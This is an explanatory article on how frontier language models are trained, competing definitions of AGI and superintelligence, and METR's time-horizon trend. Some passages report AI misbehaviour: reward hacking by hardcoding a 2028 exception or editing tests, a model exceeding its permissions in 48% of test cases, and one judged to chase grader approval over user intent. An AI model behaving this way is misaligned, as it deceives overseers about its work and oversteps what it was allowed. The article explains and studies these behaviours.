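# From current AI systems to artificial general intelligence and superintelligence: definitions, expected paths and the case for staying alert

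## How do today's AI systems work, and where did the idea of superintelligence come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be far more capable than people, or than large groups of experts, across nearly all domains. Both ideas began as speculation among mathematicians and philosophers, and are now part of the plans of the companies that build the strongest AI systems. People who work on the technology disagree sharply about how near such systems are and how dangerous they would be. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, holds that today's systems come nowhere near the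 general capabilities of people. Both views appear in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

The systems in dispute are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 they include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Each is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text.

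### How developers make a frontier model

Suppose a hotel's booking website refuses every stay that includes 29 February, and the hotel asks an AI system to find and fix the fault. Somewhere in the site's code, a function always returns 28 as the number of days in February.

This ability starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing and computer code, cut into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then looks up the actual next token. If the model gave that token probability p, the penalty, or loss, is −ln p, and the program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average loss.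 For example, if the text is a line of code about leap years and the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6. If further training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1.

Language models learn rules that nobody programs into them. For example, it is hard to predict calendar code well without parameters that encode some equivalent of the leap-year rule (every fourth year is a leap year, except century years not divisible by 400). Models learn grammar, chemistry and legal argument for the same reason, which is how training them to predict the next token produces broad knowledge.

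Pretraining needs a great deal of compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in arithmetic operations. A common approximation for training is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in the Google DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI* that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Most of that growth came from spending more on hardware, and the rest from hardware that does more calculation per dollar.

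A model fresh from pretraining is awkward to use. If someone types in the hotel's complaint, the model may well write a second complaint, because one complaint often follows another on a web forum. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, until it reliably responds as an assistant.

Then comes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly and automatically. For the booking fault, a developer would give the model the broken code and a set of tests that check whether the site accepts 29 February 2028 and still refuses 30 February. The model makes, say, sixteen attempts. A program runs the tests on each one and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If four attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. One common version of the method subtracts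 this average from each reward, which gives each successful attempt a weight of +0.75 and each failed one −0.25. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failed ones less likely. Repeating this over a huge number of tasks produces skills that weren't spelled out in any example text.

Reinforcement learning depends on results that can be checked. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, it has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction.

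Even when a task can be checked automatically, the check can differ from what the user wants. The hotel wants a working website, but the training program rewards passing tests. If the tests cover only the year 2028, an attempt that adds a special exception for 2028 earns full marks. An attempt that edits the tests might too. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, and it is a simple case of misalignment. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so.

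Developers are working on this, but their results are hard to interpret from outside. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when run without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But when its successor GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged it "pretty misaligned" in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, because it seemed to pursue whatever an AI grader would rate highly, even where the user wanted something else. This is one reviewer's impression of a different model, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure, but it does suggest that a perfect score on one kind of misbehaviour is little evidence about other kinds.

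### From a model to an agent

Until late 2024, the main way to get better answers was to train a bigger or better model. OpenAI's o1 then brought a second way into wide use, which is to use more computation when answering. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes o1 as the company's first "reasoning model". A reasoning model writes out a long stretch of working before it gives a reply. On the booking fault, the working might start with the payment page as the suspected cause, rule it out because ordinary February dates go through, and then turn to the calendar code. Each extra token of working uses compute, but the extra working tends to improve accuracy on hard problems. Reinforcement learning also strengthens the habits of working that lead to correct results.

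A model on its own only produces text. To let it repair the website, developers wrap it in an ordinary program that turns it into an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on results, with little human input. The model writes a command, such as a search of the code for the word "February". The program runs the command and adds the output to the model's input, and the model then writes its next command. By repeating this loop, the agent opens the faulty function, changes it, runs the tests, finds that a report elsewhere on the site has stopped working, fixes that too and submits the result to a person for approval.

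The parameters normally stay fixed while the agent works, so whatever it needs to remember must be in its text. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks* puts Fable 5.2's at one million tokens, enough for many whole codebases. For longer jobs, agents write notes to files and read them back later as a crude memory.

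Small error rates compound over long tasks. If a repair takes 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, with no chance to recover from mistakes, it completes the repair only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. An agent that notices a failed test and tries again does better than this, because a single mistake no longer ruins the job. Consistent with this, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 paper from the evaluation nonprofit METR, compared several years of models and found that they seemed to handle longer tasks mainly because they had become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, reasoning and using tools.

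### Where the idea of superintelligence came from

The idea that machines might overtake people is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Turing also suggested that engineers might build something like a child's mind and educate it, instead of programming an adult mind, which was a reasonable early sketch of machine learning. In a talk the following year, he said that thinking machines would probably soon surpass human abilities and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

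I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the idea its classic form in 1965. He described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever", as quoted by CBS News. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it stayed docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

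Meanwhile, researchers were promising general machines soon. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Such machines didn't arrive, and by the 1990s much of the field had turned to single tasks. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess.

The term "artificial general intelligence" dates from that same year, when Mark Gubrud used it in a paper on the military dangers of advanced technology, but it did not catch on. In the early 2000s Shane Legg, then a young AI researcher, suggested it to Ben Goertzel, who was looking for a title for a book of essays on machines with broad abilities, and this time it spread. Mitchell told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that the term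 appealed to researchers who were frustrated with systems like Deep Blue and wanted to return to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of people with more modest aims. She points out that many "narrow" projects later helped to advance machine intelligence in general.

*Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought the worry about control to a wide audience. In one of its thought experiments, an AI agent is given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and converts the solar system into computing hardware to work on it. In Bostrom's account, the goal isn't malicious, but it doesn't specify when the agent should stop or what else people care about.

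By then companies were starting to build their businesses around AGI. Legg had co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with general intelligence as its aim, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI, founded in 2015, said in its charter that it existed to build AGI safely. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues including Legg, describes how human-level AGI went within a decade from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organizations. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model likely marks the onset of AGI, as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Whether it does depends on how AGI is defined.

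### What the systems of late 2026 can do

The usual way to compare models is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Frontier models now score so close to the maximum on many benchmarks that the results can no longer rank them. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Mitchell told Scientific American of an older objection to benchmarks, that a machine that gets a certain exam score can't necessarily do what a person with that score could do.

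Evaluators have responded by setting longer jobs. METR rates models by how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, though Lee notes that the plausible range ran from 5 to 66. METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer tasks, and by the account of Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can finish some that take a person about a working week. The leap-year fault would be a small errand for such a system. At the showier end, an Anthropic engineer set Claude Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system, and TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'* describes how more than 1,000 agents wrote, tested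 and reviewed code for eight days and produced one that boots and runs. (This was a company's demonstration of its own product, so it shows what the model can do on a good day rather than how often it does it.)

The most startling result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and released on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and states that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on a single line. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis, and several independent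 checkers had accepted the proof. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, the work took about six weeks, with Alpöge choosing the avenues to explore and Claude developing the arguments. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he does not yet understand all of the proof.

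So an AI system has helped to carry out the task in Bostrom's thought experiment, without the destruction of the solar system that he imagined. How much else this shows is open to dispute. A Lean proof is about as easy to verify as the result of any task can be, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability doesn't reach far beyond mathematics and coding, so that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Tests on messier work lend this some support. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its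 employees.

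## What do AGI and ASI mean, and has AGI already arrived?

Frontier models can help mathematicians work on the Riemann hypothesis and still fall short of what a research group expects from its own staff. Researchers call a system's capabilities jagged when it is superhuman at some tasks and weak at others that people find easy. Whether a jagged system counts as AGI depends on which tasks the definition includes and how many weaknesses it allows. The choice of definition would hardly matter if AI systems improved at everything at the same pace, because a system would then pass every reasonable test at about the same time.

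The earliest definitions of AGI already differed. In 1997 Mark Gubrud described systems that could be used in place of human intelligence in essentially any phase of operations. Ben Goertzel's 2007 book of essays put more weight on autonomy and on learning to solve problems that were new to the system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes both definitions. The definitions debated today still include both concerns, usefulness and learning.

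### Performance over all possible tasks

In 2007 Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence that makes no reference to people. An agent, in their sense, is anything that takes actions in an environment and gets observations and rewards back. Its intelligence is its average reward over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

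Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, Υ(π) is its score, and μ is an environment, such as a board game or a simulated hotel. The sum, Σ, runs over all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with each extra bit. If one game needs a program of 20 bits and another needs 30, the second counts about a thousandth as much. An agent that plays perfect chess and can do nothing else scores badly, because chess is only one of the many environments in the sum.

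Nobody can calculate this score, and faster computers won't help. There are infinitely many environments, and K itself is incomputable. To see why, suppose that some program could work out K for any environment. A programmer could then build it into a slightly longer program, say 10,000 bits in all, that goes through the possible environments one by one until it finds one whose K is above a million, and prints it out. But a program of 10,000 bits has now produced that environment, so its K can't be above 10,000, which is a contradiction. (K also depends somewhat on the choice of programming language, so two languages could rank the same pair of agents differently.)

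The formula is more useful for thinking about the top of the scale. Genewein and colleagues use it to describe machine intelligence as a continuum that ends at AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score but that no real computer can run. The formula doesn't mark where AGI begins, so they define AGI by comparison with people. They call a system AGI if it performs at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, since current models already are.

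### Economic work, and a contract that depended on it

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has the advantage of focusing on consequences, since a system that met it would transform the economy however it worked internally.

The definition is also vague, because "most" could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages. A lot of valuable work is physical, so a system that did every desk job better than people might still not qualify, depending on which measure is used. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argues in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. The threshold could therefore move without any change in AI.

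For several years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this clause from 2019, when OpenAI chose Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI technologies". The charter's wording is a poor basis for a contract, and a later agreement used a criterion that was easier to measure. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, AGI would be achieved under the contract only when OpenAI had systems capable of earning its earliest investors the maximum profits they were entitled to, about $100 billion. Profit is a strange proxy for intelligence, since a narrow but very popular system might earn that much while a brilliant one that competitors copied within months might never do so.

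OpenAI also stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI, and Microsoft from a late one. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced that October, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Verification would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have expired in 2030. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, so the new terms already made less depend on the definition.

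In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap. Microsoft's license would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison and The Verge both took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead. That seems right, because the payments and the license now run to fixed dates whatever OpenAI builds.

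### Levels of AGI and the psychology of people

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 to replace the single threshold with levels. They rate a system's performance separately from its generality, the range of tasks it can handle. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at least the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" system at least the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system is better than everyone. They rated AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only "Emerging". When Genewein and colleagues write "AGI" without qualification, they mean Competent AGI.

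The levels replace a yes-or-no question with a more sensible one about degree. But Morris and colleagues didn't provide a list of tasks to test, and when a system is much better at some tasks than others, the level it is given depends largely on which tasks are tested.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It breaks this down into ten abilities based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed the theory over more than a century by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together in people. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

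| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
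| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The individual scores are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage, which covers abilities such as remembering the gist of a story or sticking to a correction in later sessions. A system with the same zero and full marks everywhere else would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, but it would be like a colleague who forgets every working day by the next morning. The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult, so GPT-5, which already had all ten points for mathematics, would gain none by proving the Riemann hypothesis.

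A deeper difficulty with borrowing from human psychology is that abilities are much less correlated in AI systems than in people. The correlation in people is part of why an employer or a doctor can learn something about a person in general from a few short tests. For an AI system, a good result on a test item is weaker evidence about anything beyond that item. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by testing many separate abilities, but they can't remove it.

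In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the framework still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The framework describes tasks that someone has to work through by hand for each new model.

Burnell and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind in March 2026, also list ten faculties, but a different ten. They include attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. Evaluators would test the system on private tasks that it can't have seen in training, then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show the share of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty. The scores don't have to be averaged, so a strong score for reasoning can't hide a weak one for learning. Burnell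 and colleagues expect a system below the human median on even one faculty to struggle with some real-world tasks.

So far this is a plan, and the published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Critics think current models are weak in these same areas.

### Skill at learning new things

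François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, argued in 2019 that developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by giving it enough training data. On this view, a high score may show only that the developers prepared the system well, and intelligence is better measured by how efficiently a system learns new skills. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that people can, as efficiently as they can.

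Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. When the test launched earlier in 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). The 99.9% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in September is therefore a very large jump, but it is one of two results for that model, and the other is 62.7%.

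ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models and let it carry forward only the notes it wrote down. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software for managing long tasks, which preserves the model's hidden working from one move to the next. It isn't obvious which result is fairer. A person playing a game also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so the second setup is arguably closer to how people play. But ARC Prize thinks a real AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup.

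The comparison with people covers efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished. With OpenAI's software and its highest effort setting, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to remain a dividing line between people and AI. The comparison counts only actions taken during the game, so it leaves out the vast amount of text and practice that went into the model beforehand, as well as the human players' upbringing.

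ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

### What would count as superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition excludes a chess program, but it leaves open whether the comparison is with one person or with many people working together. The gap between the two is large, since companies routinely design modern airliners, which no single person could do.

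Genewein and colleagues choose the harder comparison. They define an ASI as a system that reliably outperforms hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so perhaps ten times faster. With 20,000 experts, this would mean beating 200,000 years of expert work in about one year. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise a large enough group could build an ASI and give it the problem, which would make the definition circular. The ASI may consist of millions of copies of a model working in parallel.

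They considered a stricter test, under which a system is an ASI if a large group of people can no longer improve its results. They rejected it, partly because it could suggest that people would be obsolete. Even if people could contribute no further thinking, someone would still need to direct the system towards results that people want.

This leaves a wide range between AGI and ASI. A system exactly as good as a human expert in every field would surpass any actual person, since nobody is an expert in everything, but it would still fall far short of ASI. A system can also come near the ASI standard on one problem without being close to ASI overall. The Riemann proof is an example, though Claude had Alpöge's guidance, and an ASI would need to do as well on its own in virtually every field.

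### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

Seven months before GPT-6 Astra came out, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AGI already existed. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They then remove requirements that people don't meet. Nobody knows everything or avoids all mistakes, so they argue that AGI can't require perfection. People also judge one another's intelligence from behaviour alone, and Chen and colleagues think machines deserve the same treatment.

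Chen and colleagues describe three tiers of behavioural evidence, which Erika Johnson lists in the university's account of the essay: holding a conversation, performing at expert level, and making revolutionary discoveries. By early 2026 models had reached the first two. In one Turing test in 2025, people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't think it is fair to demand the third, because very few people ever reach it. They also answer other objections, such as that models need far more examples than children do to learn a concept. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that standard plays as well as one who took a single year.

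The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" partway through their argument. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story raises the related objection that they define AGI by the tasks humans can do, but when critics bring up tasks that need a body, they dismiss the demand as a bias towards humans. I think this objection is good if kept narrow.

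Being as generally intelligent as some person is a lower bar than being able to do most of the work people do. The evidence in the essay is much stronger for AI having met the lower bar than the higher one.

Other critics object to judging intelligence by behaviour. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, uses the old example of a gigantic look-up table with a stored reply to every possible message. It would converse perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent. Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in Nature, that token prediction already explains what language models do, so there is no need to infer intelligence as well. This seems hasty, because knowing how developers trained a model is different from knowing what procedures it learned. Leon Bergen, one of the essay's four authors, says that nobody has a detailed account of those procedures.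 Vannacci's standard would also imply, oddly, that people would stop counting as intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

The worry about mechanisms is also practical, because a system that gets the right answers in an unusual way may fail in unexpected cases. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's reply in Nature, cites an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back, while the models tended to give confident answers. A benchmark that scored only the ratings would miss this difference.

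Some of their other evidence is now outdated. They describe AI's mathematical successes as isolated results that mostly recombine existing techniques, and say that models struggle with long tasks. The Riemann proof and models' completion of software tasks that take a person a week are strong evidence against both points. Their claim that Chen and colleagues changed the historical meaning of AGI is also only partly right, because Gubrud's original definition was about usefulness in operations.

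At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Under the October 2025 contract, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the expert panel and could have affected OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. By September 2026, such a statement no longer affected those payments.

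A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* gives the full post, which also mentions the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems used to train Astra and the 400,000 chips due next. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* notes that Huang had announced AGI before and had recently called the term effectively meaningless. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also said that it was "sort of" here. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed with Altman's description of the term but told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. These commercial interests are a good reason to discount the announcements, but they don't affect the argument of Chen and colleagues.

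Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, complained that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. By Marcus's own list of ten criteria, Astra met only one or two, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. The list comes from a bet that Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, made in December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, will pay $20,000 to charity if AI can do fewer than eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus will pay $2,000 if it can do at least eight. In shortened form, the tasks are:

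- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar
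- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement. Very few people could produce any of these, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* argues that several of the criteria describe something closer to superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but that doesn't mean a system with fewer successes lacks it.

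The consultancy Forrester published its own criteria for AGI in August 2025 and later judged that Astra barely meets them. Committing to criteria in advance is good practice, but these are lenient. Forrester's first stage of AGI only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with the word "general".

### One model under each definition

GPT-6 Astra is a convenient test case, because so much of the dispute is about it.

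| Definition | What it requires | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | No threshold, only a score over all computable tasks | None possible |
| OpenAI's charter | Better than people at most economically valuable work | Not shown, and doubtful |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | At least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Probably yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on all ten abilities | Almost certainly no |
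| Burnell and colleagues | No single threshold; a profile across ten faculties | Unknown, as no profile exists |
| ARC Prize | Learns any skill that people can, as efficiently as they can | Very strong on one test; not shown in general |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | No, by Marcus's count |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Beats tens of thousands of experts in virtually all fields | No |

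The charter is hard to apply because nobody has tested a model on a representative sample of all valuable work. The nearest figure from the launch is the 72.6% that The Tribune reports for OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer software. An office worker who failed more than a quarter of such tasks would need a lot of supervision, and the test leaves out physical work. Hong also found that even the later GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its staff.

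The claim that Astra is a "Competent AGI" is the easiest of the human comparisons to defend. Astra far exceeds the median skilled adult in mathematics, programming and breadth of knowledge, and because the definition requires competence only at "most" tasks, it can be poor at a fair number of others. It would no longer qualify if the tasks came mainly from jobs that depend on months of accumulated experience with the same people.

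On the Hendrycks scale, by contrast, a single serious gap is enough to fail. Forrester notes that what Astra learns during a run is lost when the run ends. If that earns it the same zero for long-term memory storage as GPT-5, it can't score above 90%, however good it is at everything else. (Notes saved to files might earn it some credit, depending on how strictly the testers apply the rules.)

Much of the disagreement is about whether AGI means matching people at most things or at all of them. Walsh says he is confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, and even one such thing would show that Astra isn't AGI if the term means matching people at everything, but not if it means matching them at most things. More test results will narrow the dispute about what Astra can do, but they can't show which definition to adopt.

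For safety, it is often more useful to ask whether a model has particular dangerous abilities than whether it is AGI. OpenAI's safety rules set thresholds for such abilities, and Astra is the first model the company has placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity. As Axios explains, this means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Once OpenAI saw that the model might reach this level, it slowed the release to do more safety testing, without needing to decide whether Astra was AGI.

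## How fast are AI systems improving, and how far can the trend be extended?

On MMLU, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. The small gain after 2023 therefore doesn't show that progress almost stopped.

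In March 2025 METR proposed a measure called the time horizon, which has no built-in maximum. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's chart of time horizons is probably the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially, but critics have attacked almost every step of the method behind it.

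### From timed tasks to a time horizon

For much of 2026, METR's test consisted of 228 software tasks, from looking up a fact to jobs that take a person more than a day. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR turns the results into one number per model.

Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which stops one very slow attempt from dominating. For 29% of the tasks METR couldn't get enough valid times and used an expert's figure instead. Each model then attempts the same tasks several times without help, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. How long the model takes doesn't matter. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

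ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is the rate at which its odds fall as tasks get longer. Because the equation uses the logarithm of time, going from one minute to two lowers the odds by the same factor as going from one hour to two. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

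The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the November 2025 model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Its odds of success therefore fall from 4:1 to 1:1 as tasks get about 10.7 times longer, or 3.4 doublings, which means each doubling cuts the odds by about a third. At that rate, the model would have a 40% chance of completing a task that takes a person nearly ten hours, twice its 50% horizon. A model with a five-hour horizon thus fails at many shorter tasks and succeeds at some much longer ones.

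METR calculates each model's time horizon without using its release date. The date only determines where the horizon is plotted on the chart, so the exponential trend is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

### The measured pace

In METR's first chart, which covered models from 2019 to 2025, the best model's horizon doubled about every seven months. Early in 2026, METR revised its set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time over the whole period stayed the same, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In METR's update of November 20, 2026, the doubling time was about 3.6 months, according to Faisal, citing a report in The Information.

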